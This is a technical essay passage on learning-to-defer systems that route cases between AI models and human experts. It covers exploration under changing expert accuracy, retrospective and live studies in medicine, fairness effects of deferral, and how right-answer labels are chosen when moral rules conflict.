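Suppose the safeguarding lead has a bad week and is right only 70% of the time, while the assistant is right 90%. The system sensibly stops sending her cases. A week later she is back at 95%, but the system may never detect this because it has no new answers from her. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A learned timetable can help if her recovery follows the usual pattern, as after a lunch break, but not if she was ill.

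The opposite mistake, overrating the lead, tends to correct itself, because the system keeps sending her cases and her errors soon show up if somebody checks her decisions. Overrating the assistant is as hard to correct as underrating the lead, because both result in fewer deferrals and so less evidence about how deferrals turn out.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* addresses the risk of overrating the language model. The paper's system learns whether the model was right only after an expert reviews the question, so a lucky run of right answers could lead it to stop asking. The algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the completed reviews. With 50,000 rounds planned, a model that got 9 of its first 10 reviewed answers right is treated as only 16% accurate. After 900 right answers out of 1,000, the figure is 84%. The system defers a lot at first and gradually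 stops as evidence builds up, although a long queue still makes it answer more questions itself. In the worst case, the total extra loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

Another approach is to choose at random now and then. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while it works, as experts come and go and their skills change. The system gets feedback on whether the option it chose was right, even when it answered the case itself, but none on the other options. At round *t*, it picks at random from all the available options with probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>, capped at one half. The chance is one in ten at round 1,000 and one in a hundred at round 1,000,000.

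The system makes about 150 random choices in the first thousand rounds, and any of them may be bad. Dang and colleagues proved that, under fairly strong assumptions about the data, the total extra loss over *T* rounds, compared with the best fixed rule of the kind they consider, grows no faster than *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. With a thousand times as many rounds, the bound on the total is a hundred times higher, and the bound on the average extra loss per round falls to a tenth.

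In one of their experiments, the system sorted 100,000 news stories into four topics with help from three simulated experts, whose specialities gradually shifted between topics. The system's accuracy kept rising as the experts changed, under a different exploration schedule that made about 6% of its choices random. In another experiment, the experts gave human labels with enough noise added that each was right only about 44% of the time. The system got 65.2% of images right, compared with 61.5% for one that kept cases when its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise chose an expert at random. The experts in that test didn't change, so it gives little evidence about whether the system would notice a recovery.

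"Everything available" includes the answers. The counselling service would be choosing among two answers and three people, so two in five random choices would disclose or withhold a client's message without anyone having judged it. The service could restrict the random choices to people, as in the random assignments that Alves and colleagues suggest. Lykouris and Weng instead limit exploration by allowing only one post at a time into the queue solely to get its label.

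Exploration is slow when cases are rare, even if the router explores only among people. If the service sent one conflict in twenty to the safeguarding lead as a check and needed 20 of her answers to see that she had recovered, it would need 400 conflicts, which would take more than three years at ten a month. It could check her more often, but then more clients' messages would go to someone the router predicts will do worse, mainly for the benefit of later clients.

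## Does deferral make decisions more accurate and fairer when people are involved?

In many deferral experiments, the expert is a computer program, as in Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 tests. Such an expert helps researchers find faults in a loss function, but they choose how accurate it is.

Other studies reuse answers that people gave earlier. Researchers take cases that both a person and a model have judged, then calculate what would have happened if a rejector had chosen between them. Raghu and colleagues' study of diabetic retinopathy and the tests with CIFAR-10H annotators both used this method. The human mistakes are real, but people made them without knowing that a model would later hand over some of the cases.

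A more realistic test gives deferred cases to people who know that a model has deferred, but such experiments seem to be rare. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) write in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that most evaluations simulate the collaboration using decisions that people and models made separately. They cite one earlier experiment with live participants.

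### CoDoC and breast cancer screening

Some of the strongest medical results come from replaying past decisions. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) introduced a system called CoDoC. Hospitals often can't modify the diagnostic models they buy, so CoDoC uses only the model's confidence score. It estimates from past cases how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, and smooths the estimates because there may be few cases of disease. It then defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where they do better.

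The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. For each woman, CoDoC used either the model's answer or the decision the readers had recorded at the time.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
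|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last setting would have caused about 200 fewer false alarms than the two readers and found about three more cancers. It would also have cut human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the figures in the table imply about 20%.

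The other setting would have found about 14 more cancers but also raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues still class its false-alarm rate as "non-inferior" to the readers' because their test allowed it to be up to five percentage points higher. That margin is generous, since five points would mean almost 1,300 extra false alarms in this group of women.

The researchers also tested CoDoC with another developer's model on 7,074 American breast exams. CoDoC and the radiologists both detected 96.7% of the cancers, but CoDoC correctly cleared 90.9% of the women without cancer, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so missing one more would have lowered the detection rate by more than three percentage points.

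CoDoC didn't help every model. In Dhaka, Bangladesh, the researchers tested it with five commercial systems that use chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of them without detecting significantly fewer cases, but it didn't improve the best two. To find out whether a better rule would have helped those two, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and trained the rule on the test cases themselves. Even with this advantage, the rule hardly improved on either model. A clinic could run the same check before paying for a deferral system, although the check covers only rules based on the confidence score. A rejector that also used the X-ray might do better.

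All these results are retrospective. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as "hypothetical" when it announced CoDoC, and Dvijotham and colleagues write that prospective studies still need to confirm the benefit. The replay assumes that the English readers would make the same decisions with CoDoC as they made without it. They made those decisions while reading every mammogram, and fewer than 2% of the women had cancer. With CoDoC, they would see fewer, harder cases and might know that a model had been unsure about each one, so they might look more carefully or call more women back to be safe.

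### What people do with a deferred case

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model predicted whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred when its confidence was low. Each of 198 people recruited online looked at 80 of the deferred photographs and said whether an animal was present. Each photograph came with a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither.

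People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think the message led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

Showing the model's prediction made people less accurate overall. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so its correct predictions could help less. In this experiment, the best policy was to tell people about the deferral and hide the model's prediction. Bondi and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

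Jabbour and colleagues ran a pre-registered experiment in which 259 clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. They decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, for heart failure and for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

Each clinician first judged three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw the model's predictions for all three conditions. For the other group, the software hid every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers the decisions for which the software hid the prediction, or would have hidden it:

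| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice that the model had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. A replay of decisions made without AI would have used the 31% figure. The difference between 55% and 62% overall accuracy was not statistically significant, so a study that measured only accuracy could have missed the change in the kind of error clinicians made. In these patients, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

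Clinicians may have taken the notice as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference reliably.

The cases without AI always came first in the experiment, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change. Clinicians also made all the decisions and could often still see the model's predictions about the patient's other conditions, so this wasn't a complete handover.

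### When deferral changes the expert

The standard theory treats α(*x*), the expert's chance of being right, as something the router can learn but not change. But the deferral itself may change her answer, unlike fatigue, which may build up during the day whether or not the router sends her a particular case. Her chance of being right is α<sub>0</sub>(*x*) when she works without the system and α<sub>r</sub>(*x*) when a rule *r* sends her the case. Replays measure α<sub>0</sub>, but the system loss depends on α<sub>r</sub>.

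Suppose a model is right on 75% of some kind of scan and a radiologist working alone is right on 80%. A rule based on her past answers will defer these scans to her, for an expected gain of five percentage points. If she takes the deferral as a sign that nothing is wrong and her accuracy falls to 70%, the system loses five points instead. But if deferral makes her concentrate and raises her accuracy to 84%, the rule will wrongly keep other scans on which the model is right 82% of the time, because it still uses her old accuracy of 80%.

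A hospital could measure α<sub>r</sub> by using a rule and recording the radiologist's answers. But retraining on those answers would change the rule, and so change the cases she gets and what she expects of them. The hospital might have to repeat the process several times, and the consistency theorems don't guarantee that the rule would ever stop changing, because they assume a fixed expert.

The wording of the deferral notice also matters, so a hospital should test it along with the rule. At the counselling service, the safeguarding lead may treat the deferral of the client's message as a warning in itself, and disclose the message more readily than she did similar ones in the past. If most deferred messages turned out to be harmless, she might start disclosing them less readily.

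### Three simulated decision-makers

Whether deferral is fair depends on who is affected by the errors. CoDoC gives one encouraging example. For women over 70 in the English data, the diagnostic model raised significantly more false alarms than a human reader. CoDoC deferred more of their cases, although it never saw their ages, and so avoided many of the extra false alarms. It still didn't outperform the reader for this group.

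To make decisions fairer, Madras and colleagues added a training penalty for differences between two groups' error rates, counting false positives and false negatives equally. They used two datasets. COMPAS records whether criminal defendants reoffended, and they compared black and non-black defendants. Heritage Health covers patients' coexisting illnesses, and they compared patients over and under 70. Suitable records of human decisions were hard to get, so they trained neural networks to simulate three kinds of human decision-maker, giving each network some information that the model lacked.

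The accurate decision-maker had an error rate of 24% on COMPAS, compared with 29% for an ordinary model, but it was trained without regard to fairness. Learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than rejection learning. Most of the benefit came from fairer decisions on the cases the model did not defer.

Madras and colleagues created a biased decision-maker by reversing the penalty on unequal error rates, so that training rewarded them. The deferral system adapted by changing how often it deferred overall and by deferring at different rates for the two groups, whereas rejection learning can't adapt in this way.

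To create the inconsistent decision-maker, the researchers reversed 30% of the answers about younger defendants in COMPAS and about men in the health data. This made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The best deferral systems were still more accurate than either, because they sent the decision-maker more cases from the group it judged reliably. When the researchers divided the cases into four subgroups and compared each system's accuracy on its worst subgroup, the deferral systems that were most accurate overall also did best, so they didn't gain accuracy by neglecting a minority.

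These are favourable conditions for deferral. On COMPAS, the simulated decision-maker's extra information was whether the defendant had *violently* reoffended, which reveals the right answer for everyone who had. No judge has that information when deciding on bail. The system also had the decision-maker's answers for thousands of training cases, and a real person's biases may be harder to learn from fewer cases.

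### A fair expert in a less fair system

Mozannar and Sontag found that deferral can also make a system less fair than either the model or the expert alone. They used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, leaving aside whether such labels can be moral truths. A language model identified which tweets were probably in African-American English. They measured unfairness as the gap between the two dialect groups' false positive rates, where a false positive is a harmless tweet that the system flags. One simulated expert was about 90% accurate on both groups.

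| Who decides | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 88.3% | 0.226 |
| Expert alone | 89.8% | 0.03 |
| Separate confidence estimates | 93.2% | 0.449 |
| Mozannar and Sontag's joint loss | 93.4% | 0.294 |
| Rule given the expert's true accuracy | 93.6% | 0.32 |

The system that compared separate confidence estimates was five points more accurate than the classifier, but its gap was about twice as large. Even the rule that used the expert's true accuracy and each tweet's dialect had a larger gap than the classifier.

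Suppose, for example, that two dialect groups each have 100 harmless tweets. The classifier wrongly flags 40 in group A and 20 in group B, while the expert wrongly flags 10% in either group. In group B, the classifier is unsure about 30 tweets, including all 20 it would wrongly flag. The system defers these 30 to the expert, who wrongly flags 3, so group B's errors fall from 20 to 3. In group A, the classifier is overconfident about every tweet, so the system defers none and all 40 errors remain.

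| Who decides | Group A wrongly flagged | Group B wrongly flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Expert | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Combined system | 40 | 3 | 37 |

Total errors fall from 60 to 43, but only group B benefits, because the expert's fairness doesn't help people whose cases she never sees. Mozannar and Sontag report the gap between groups but not each group's rate, so their result may have come about differently.

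Combining a classifier with a less fair expert can even reduce the gap. Another of their simulated experts made more mistakes on tweets that weren't in African-American English and had a gap of 0.084. With this expert, the system that used separate confidence estimates had a gap of 0.15, smaller than the classifier's own. An organisation therefore can't check whether a deferral system is fair by auditing its classifier and its staff separately.

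Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, give an example in which the gap appears even though the classifier and the human are both perfectly fair by the chosen measure. We can picture it as four loan applicants, two from each group, who should all get a loan:

| Applicant | Group | Classifier | Human | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
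| 1 | A | Approves | Refuses | Approves |
| 2 | A | Refuses | Approves | Approves |
| 3 | B | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| 4 | B | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The classifier and the human each approve half of each group. Deferral corrects both mistakes in group A, where either the classifier or the human is right about each applicant, but it can't help in group B, where both make the same mistake. The combined system therefore approves everyone in group A and half of group B. With this classifier and this human, no deferral rule that is right more than half the time can approve both groups at the same rate. A rule could close the gap only by wrongly refusing someone in group A, which wouldn't help applicant 4, though changing the classifier might.

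### Constraining the whole system

Charusaie and Samadi therefore choose the classifier and the rejector together and apply the fairness limit to the system's final answers. Their method minimizes the system's loss while keeping a chosen measure within a limit. This measure could be the difference between the groups' error rates or the share of cases sent to a human, and the theory allows several limits at once.

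For example, suppose a platform wants to limit the difference in how often it flags tweets from two dialect groups. Let 1 mean "flag" and 0 mean "leave up", and write μ<sub>1</sub>(*x*) for the probability that the moderator would flag the tweet. The best rule gives each option a score and picks the highest:

- leave up: η<sub>0</sub>(*x*);
- flag: η<sub>1</sub>(*x*) − *ks*;
- defer: α(*x*) − *ks* · μ<sub>1</sub>(*x*).

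The number *s* is 1 divided by the group's share of all tweets, positive for one group and negative for the other. The constant *k* sets the strength of the correction, and the method searches for the value that just meets the limit. If *k* is 0, this is the ordinary deferral rule. Otherwise, the rule penalizes flagging in the group that the system flags too often and rewards it in the other. Deferring gets the same penalty or reward, multiplied by the chance that the moderator will flag the tweet. The system therefore has to predict whether she will flag the tweet, as well as whether she will be right.

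Suppose the groups are equally large and *k* is 0.05, so *ks* is 0.1 for the over-flagged group and −0.1 for the other. A tweet has a 60% chance of being harmless, and the moderator has a 62% chance of being right and a 70% chance of flagging it.

| Option | No limit | Over-flagged group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flag | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Defer | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

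The limit means the moderator gets the tweet only if it comes from the group the system flags less often, whereas she would otherwise get it whichever group it came from. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing the author's group and treating otherwise identical cases differently, which some people would consider unfair in itself.

The best rule may also need to use chance. Suppose moderators can review 10% of all tweets, and two kinds are worth deferring, each making up 8% of the total. The system can defer all of one kind and a randomly chosen quarter of the other. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best non-random rule is NP-hard even when the only limit is on human time, because it can amount to packing items of different sizes into a knapsack. Allowing randomness makes the problem much easier, but two people with identical cases may then be treated differently by chance.

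The researchers tested the method on COMPAS, using recorded predictions from people who had read descriptions of 1,000 defendants. It could reach smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants than systems based on the methods of Madras and colleagues and of Mozannar and Sontag, but it wasn't necessarily more accurate when the limit on the gap was loose. A second test used 1.6 million rows of census survey data to predict income, with a simulated expert who was 85% accurate for white people and 60% accurate for everyone else. The system stayed within its limits on new data and became more accurate as the researchers loosened them.

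In both tests, the human answers did not depend on what the system did. The method relies on estimates of μ<sub>1</sub> and α, but deferral can change both quantities. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians gave fewer of the needed treatments after being told that the model had deferred. If moderators also became less likely to flag deferred tweets, and the change was larger for one dialect than the other, a system that met its fairness limit in testing could exceed it in use.

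## What counts as the right answer when moral rules conflict?

Every loss function in learning to defer compares an answer with a reference label. For a mammogram, a biopsy can eventually supply the label. When two moral rules conflict, somebody has to choose the label, and that choice can determine whether the model or a human decides the case.

Take conversations that look to the router like the client's message about his brother. Suppose that the safeguarding lead discloses in 90% of them and the privacy officer withholds in 80%. Their expert correctness probabilities, α, depend entirely on the label:

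| Reference label | Lead's α | Privacy officer's α | Who gets the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 0.9 | 0.2 | Safeguarding lead |
| Withhold | 0.1 | 0.8 | Privacy officer |

Neither colleague decides anything differently in the two rows. But with the first label the message goes to someone who will probably disclose it, and with the second to someone who will probably withhold it, so whoever writes the labels has largely decided what happens to the client. (If the label never varied, an ideal classifier would always match it and the assistant could answer alone. The BACP framework rules that out, so the choice here is between people.)

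In practice the labels would probably be mixed. If a share *p* of them are *disclose*, and neither colleague has any information about the label beyond the transcript, the lead's α is 0.1 + 0.8*p* and the privacy officer's is 0.8 − 0.6*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5, so raising the share of *disclose* labels from 49% to 51% would move all of these messages from the privacy officer to the lead.

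### Five places to get a label

The service could ask members of the public what it should do and record the majority's answer. α then measures how often a colleague agrees with most people. But public opinion is hard to measure accurately. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers often recruit labellers, are younger and whiter than the country as a whole. A panel can also miss the majority view by chance. If 55% of the public favours disclosure, a randomly chosen panel of three will vote to withhold about 43% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 16% of the time. A vote also gives the same weight to people who would bear the consequences of a decision and people who wouldn't.

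A panel of specialists is the usual choice in medicine, and α then measures agreement with a profession. The choice of profession matters because safeguarding leads and privacy lawyers might label the client's message in opposite ways. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of labelling practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven". They count lived experience as a kind of expertise, so a panel could reasonably include former clients and people whom clients have threatened.

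The panel doesn't have to produce a single label. *Learn2Agree* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studied tasks such as judging pain-related behaviour from how patients move, where physiotherapists can disagree and no objective test settles the matter. It scored a model by how well it agreed with the specialists, relative to how well they agreed with each other. The service could similarly define α as the average share of the panel that agrees with a colleague. This keeps the disagreement in the data but still rewards siding with the majority. When a panel of three splits two to one, the majority answer agrees with two of the three members, but only one of the three pairs of members agrees. Anyone who always sides with the majority will therefore appear to do better than the specialists.

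The service could also treat the wishes of the person affected as the right answer, and α would then measure how well a colleague predicts them. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where relatives often have to say what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that the decision should follow the answer, and α covers only the factual question.

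Relatives and other surrogates find that question difficult. Across the studies reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, they matched the patient's own answer at a median rate of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. Even the patients' answers are substitutes for the true labels. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that nobody can find out what patients want once they are incapacitated, so most researchers ask them beforehand about hypothetical situations. Some surrogates may also be answering a different question. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

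Treatment decisions mainly affect one person, but the client's message affects at least two. The client refused disclosure in the message, so no one needs to predict his wishes, and if they set the label, it is *withhold*. His brother would presumably choose *disclose*.

If the label comes from the institution's policy, α measures compliance with that policy. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) describes how an organisation might write such a policy for a care robot whose user tells it not to give her medication. The people involved decide how to weigh her autonomy against the risk to her health, given how urgent the medication is. Programmers then write this decision as a rule with exceptions. Townsend and colleagues expressly don't claim that the decision is morally correct.

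A policy that specific hardly needs a router, because software can follow it. The BACP framework is much less specific, and it gives a label only after someone has judged whether a risk is serious and immediate. Policies therefore tend to provide the clearest labels for the cases that least need a person.

Finally, the service could define the right answer as whatever the colleague handling the case would conclude on reflection. α then measures how often her answer on the day matches her considered one. People do not always give the same answer to the same dilemma. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about causing one person's death to save five others, then gave them the same dilemmas about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% switched sides.

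Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, repeating some pairs over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, participants gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for three controversial pairs. If a person's usual answer is the label, those percentages are her α.

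A low α of this kind may only mean that someone found the case hard or reconsidered. A colleague who discloses every message without reading it has an α of 1, so a router that chose the colleague with the highest α would send moral conflicts to the most rigid one. The α values also can't show whose judgement is better, because each colleague now has her own label.

### Two labels that break the method

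Collecting a second, considered answer takes time, so a service might record the chosen colleague's decision as the correct answer. That colleague's answer then always matches the label, and α is 1 for everyone. The measured error rate on deferred cases is therefore zero. No class probability can be higher than 1, so without fees the system always defers.

When fees are included, the router picks the person with the lowest fee, so in the earlier example it would send every message to the privacy officer. An organisation could build such a router unintentionally if its only record of each old case is the decision of whoever handled it.

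The opposite problem arises if the label is the opinion of one person drawn at random from a group that disagrees. Suppose the group splits 55 to 45 in favour of disclosure, and everyone has read the same transcript. The assistant's best guess is *disclose*, which matches the label 55% of the time. If a colleague discloses such messages with probability μ, then

α = 0.55μ + 0.45(1 − μ).

This is largest when μ is 1, at 0.55. It is 0.505 for a colleague whose answers split the same way as the group's. Nobody here has extra information about the label, so the independence result applies and no human can beat the assistant's best guess. If asking a colleague carries any penalty, the system should never do it.

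Deferral therefore looks useless where people disagree most. Under Chow's rule, with the earlier threshold of 0.8, the assistant would have passed the message on. Under the deferral rule, it keeps the message because the disagreement that makes it unsure also lowers every colleague's α.

Using the whole group's majority view as the label doesn't help. The label is then *disclose* every time, so an assistant that has learned this matches the label 100% of the time, and the data no longer show that 45% disagree. A service might still want a person to decide, for example so that someone is accountable, but a loss that only counts mismatches with a label gives no weight to that.

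The counsellor could still do better than the assistant if she knew something the assistant didn't that also affected the labels, such as that the client had once attacked his brother. That advantage comes from knowing a fact about the client, so she doesn't have it when people still disagree after learning everything she knows.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Fleisig and colleagues call the usual practice of combining several people's answers into one true label the "longstanding paradigm". They contrast it with perspectivist work, which treats differences between labellers as information. They think there may be no single true label, either because the instructions are unclear or because reasonable people who understand the task disagree.

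Perspectivist researchers may train a model on each person's answers separately, or train it to predict how opinion will divide. However, Fleisig and colleagues cite a review which found that most perspectivist papers still test their models against an averaged label. They attribute this to models usually having to give one output, and to researchers having few other ways to judge them. A deferral system also has to give one output, since it either discloses the client's message or doesn't.

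A router could still use a forecast of disagreement, for instance as a reason to involve a person even when her α is low. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tested whether a model can make such forecasts. They used arguments that people had labelled with the values behind them, such as achievement or personal security, and took the labels from the four people who had labelled the most arguments in common. For each of eight values, a model predicted whether those four would disagree about its presence in an argument.

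The models were scored on F1, which combines the share of flagged arguments that were disputed with the share of disputed arguments that the model found, and has a maximum of 1. The best model trained directly on disagreement scored 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting each person's answer separately and then looking for differences scored at most 0.36. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers could balance the training data only for the direct approach. But it suggests that a system with a separate model of each colleague may be bad at noticing when colleagues will disagree.

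The result is also limited as evidence about conflicts between moral rules, because the four people were identifying which values an argument appealed to. They could agree about that while disagreeing about what to do. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may be due to careless labelling.

Language models have trouble estimating how divided people are about moral verdicts. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgements from readers. They asked each model about each dilemma once for every human judgement, then compared the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable with the share of readers who did. The shares were close when readers agreed. When readers split nearly evenly, the average gap was about 34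 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT models and 30 for a panel of models from several companies. Models often gave the same verdict almost every time they were asked about a dilemma, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also found that models can match people in clear cases and differ sharply from them in contested ones.

Newer models may have improved, but the error matters for any system that uses a model's confidence to decide what to hand over. With a gap of 0.3, a model could estimate an 85 to 15 split on a question that divides people 55 to 45. Even Chow's rule, with a threshold of 0.8, would then let the model answer.

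### Which conflicts can be labelled?

Some moral cases can have a sound label. Many apparent moral conflicts are disagreements about facts or about what a rule means, and people widely agree on some of the rest. The client's message raises a factual question (is he likely to hurt his brother?), an interpretive one (does this count as a risk of "immediate serious harm"?) and a question of value (how large a risk justifies breaking his confidence?).

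Different remedies suit different kinds of uncertainty. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate word pairs for similarity and online comments for toxicity, using a method that separated each rater's own uncertainty from disagreement between raters. For the tenth of items that raters found most ambiguous, adding context reduced the ambiguity by 21% for the word pairs and 26% for the comments. For the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines drawn from a discussion reduced the disagreement by 22% for the word pairs but only 11% for the comments, so most of it remained. Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% for the word pairs and 4% for the comments.

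Factual questions are the best suited to labels, because events can show who was right. At the counselling service, this works only in some cases, because a disclosure can change the outcome. A person's α for the factual question would measure how well she predicts danger, which is a sensible basis for routing.

However, factual labels can't simply stand in for judgments about whether a rule was broken. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented simple rules, including a dress code and a list of dogs banned from an apartment building. Some people weren't shown the rules and said only whether each prohibited feature was present, such as a dog being large. Others saw the rule and said whether a photograph or comment broke it. Any one prohibited feature was enough to break a rule, so logically the answers should have matched. But the factual answers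 implied more violations, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments and by 15 to 20 points for school meals and dogs. Models trained on the factual answers also found too many violations.

These were low-stakes rules, and counsellors may behave differently. But if the service asked labellers only whether a message named a possible victim and mentioned a time, then treated a yes to both as *disclose*, it might label more messages *disclose* than its own staff would after reading them.

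For interpretive questions, whoever is responsible for the rule can decide what it means and publish the answer. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks people for their own views, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply strict guidelines. If BACP ruled that a violent thought without a plan is not an immediate risk, labellers could apply that ruling whether or not they agreed with it, and α would measure how accurately a colleague applies it.

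Without such rulings, the same words can lead to very different decisions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) asked five open models whether replies in real conversations complied with 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

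He et al. then looked for clearer wordings. They had one model interpret each rule in twelve ways borrowed from legal practice, and measured disagreement on a scale from 0 (all twelve interpretations give the same verdict) to 1 (an even split). One rule required replies to "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights, among other things. Changing "respect" to "not infringe upon" cut the average disagreement from 0.345 to 0.096. Part of the apparent conflict between principles may therefore come from how the rules are worded, at least when models interpret them.

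But a rule that everyone reads the same way may no longer be the rule its writers wanted. The original rule on torture and slavery required replies to discourage and oppose them, while the clearer version only forbids promoting or condoning them. Most people who checked the new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee that a reworded rule matches the rulemaker's intent.

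That leaves questions of value, where people agree on the facts and the wording but weigh the considerations differently. Some have labels few people would dispute, as in Plato's case of the borrowed weapon. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 short moral cases and found that they agreed on about 88% of the verdicts. Three leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the majority's verdict equally often.

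The reasons varied much more. When people said which principles made an everyday action wrong, their choices overlapped by only 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overlap between people and models was 0.35. A label that records only the verdict is good enough for cases like these but less reliable as a guide to new ones, because someone who objects to the lie itself and someone who objects to the harm it caused will disagree about a harmless lie.

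Contested questions of value are different. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' kidney pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years, had waited 3 and had no dependants. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time. They all had the same facts and a clear question, so more context or better drafting would not have removed the split. It wasn't mostly indecision either, since individual participants gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. A hospital could still record one patient as the right answer, but a doctor's α on such cases would then measure how far she shares the priorities of whoever wrote it.

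## Who is best placed to resolve a moral conflict?

Since α can't settle who should decide a question of value, a service could try to choose whoever is best placed to do so. But "best placed" can mean at least four things, and at the counselling service they point to different people:

| Meaning of "best placed" | Who that might be | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to judge correctly from the same facts | Safeguarding lead | She has weighed many earlier threats |
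| Better informed about this case | Duty counsellor | She has talked with the client before |
| Authorised to decide | Privacy officer | Suppose the service's policy gives this officer the final say on disclosure without consent |
| Affected by the outcome, or answerable for it | The client and his brother, or the service's director | The two men would live with the consequences, and the director would have to answer a complaint |

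An α score depends on both a person's judgement and the information they have. In the earlier example, the counsellor matched the label in 85% of similar cases and the lead in 80%. Suppose the lead would reach 90% if the counsellor shared what she knows about the client. The counsellor's α is higher only because she has more information, and the service would do better to have her brief the lead and let the lead decide. Neither score shows who has the right to decide or who will bear the consequences.

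In *Are there moral experts?*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher Sarah McGrath makes a similar distinction between impure and pure moral deference. A student who accepts a history lecturer's view of which Nazi was the worst defers impurely, because he is relying on the lecturer's knowledge of what each man did. In pure moral deference, two people have the same facts and one adopts the other's verdict because she thinks the other judges better. McGrath's example is a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but believes it is wrong because his wife told him so. Most people find pure deference odder than impure deference.

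McGrath also separates knowing best from having the right to decide. A board that reviews medical research can stop a study, but that power doesn't show that its members have better moral judgement than the researchers. She worries that people infer better judgement from the right to decide. A router makes the opposite mistake easy, because it could send decisions to a colleague based on her score without anyone asking whether she has the authority to make them.

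### Singer's case for moral experts

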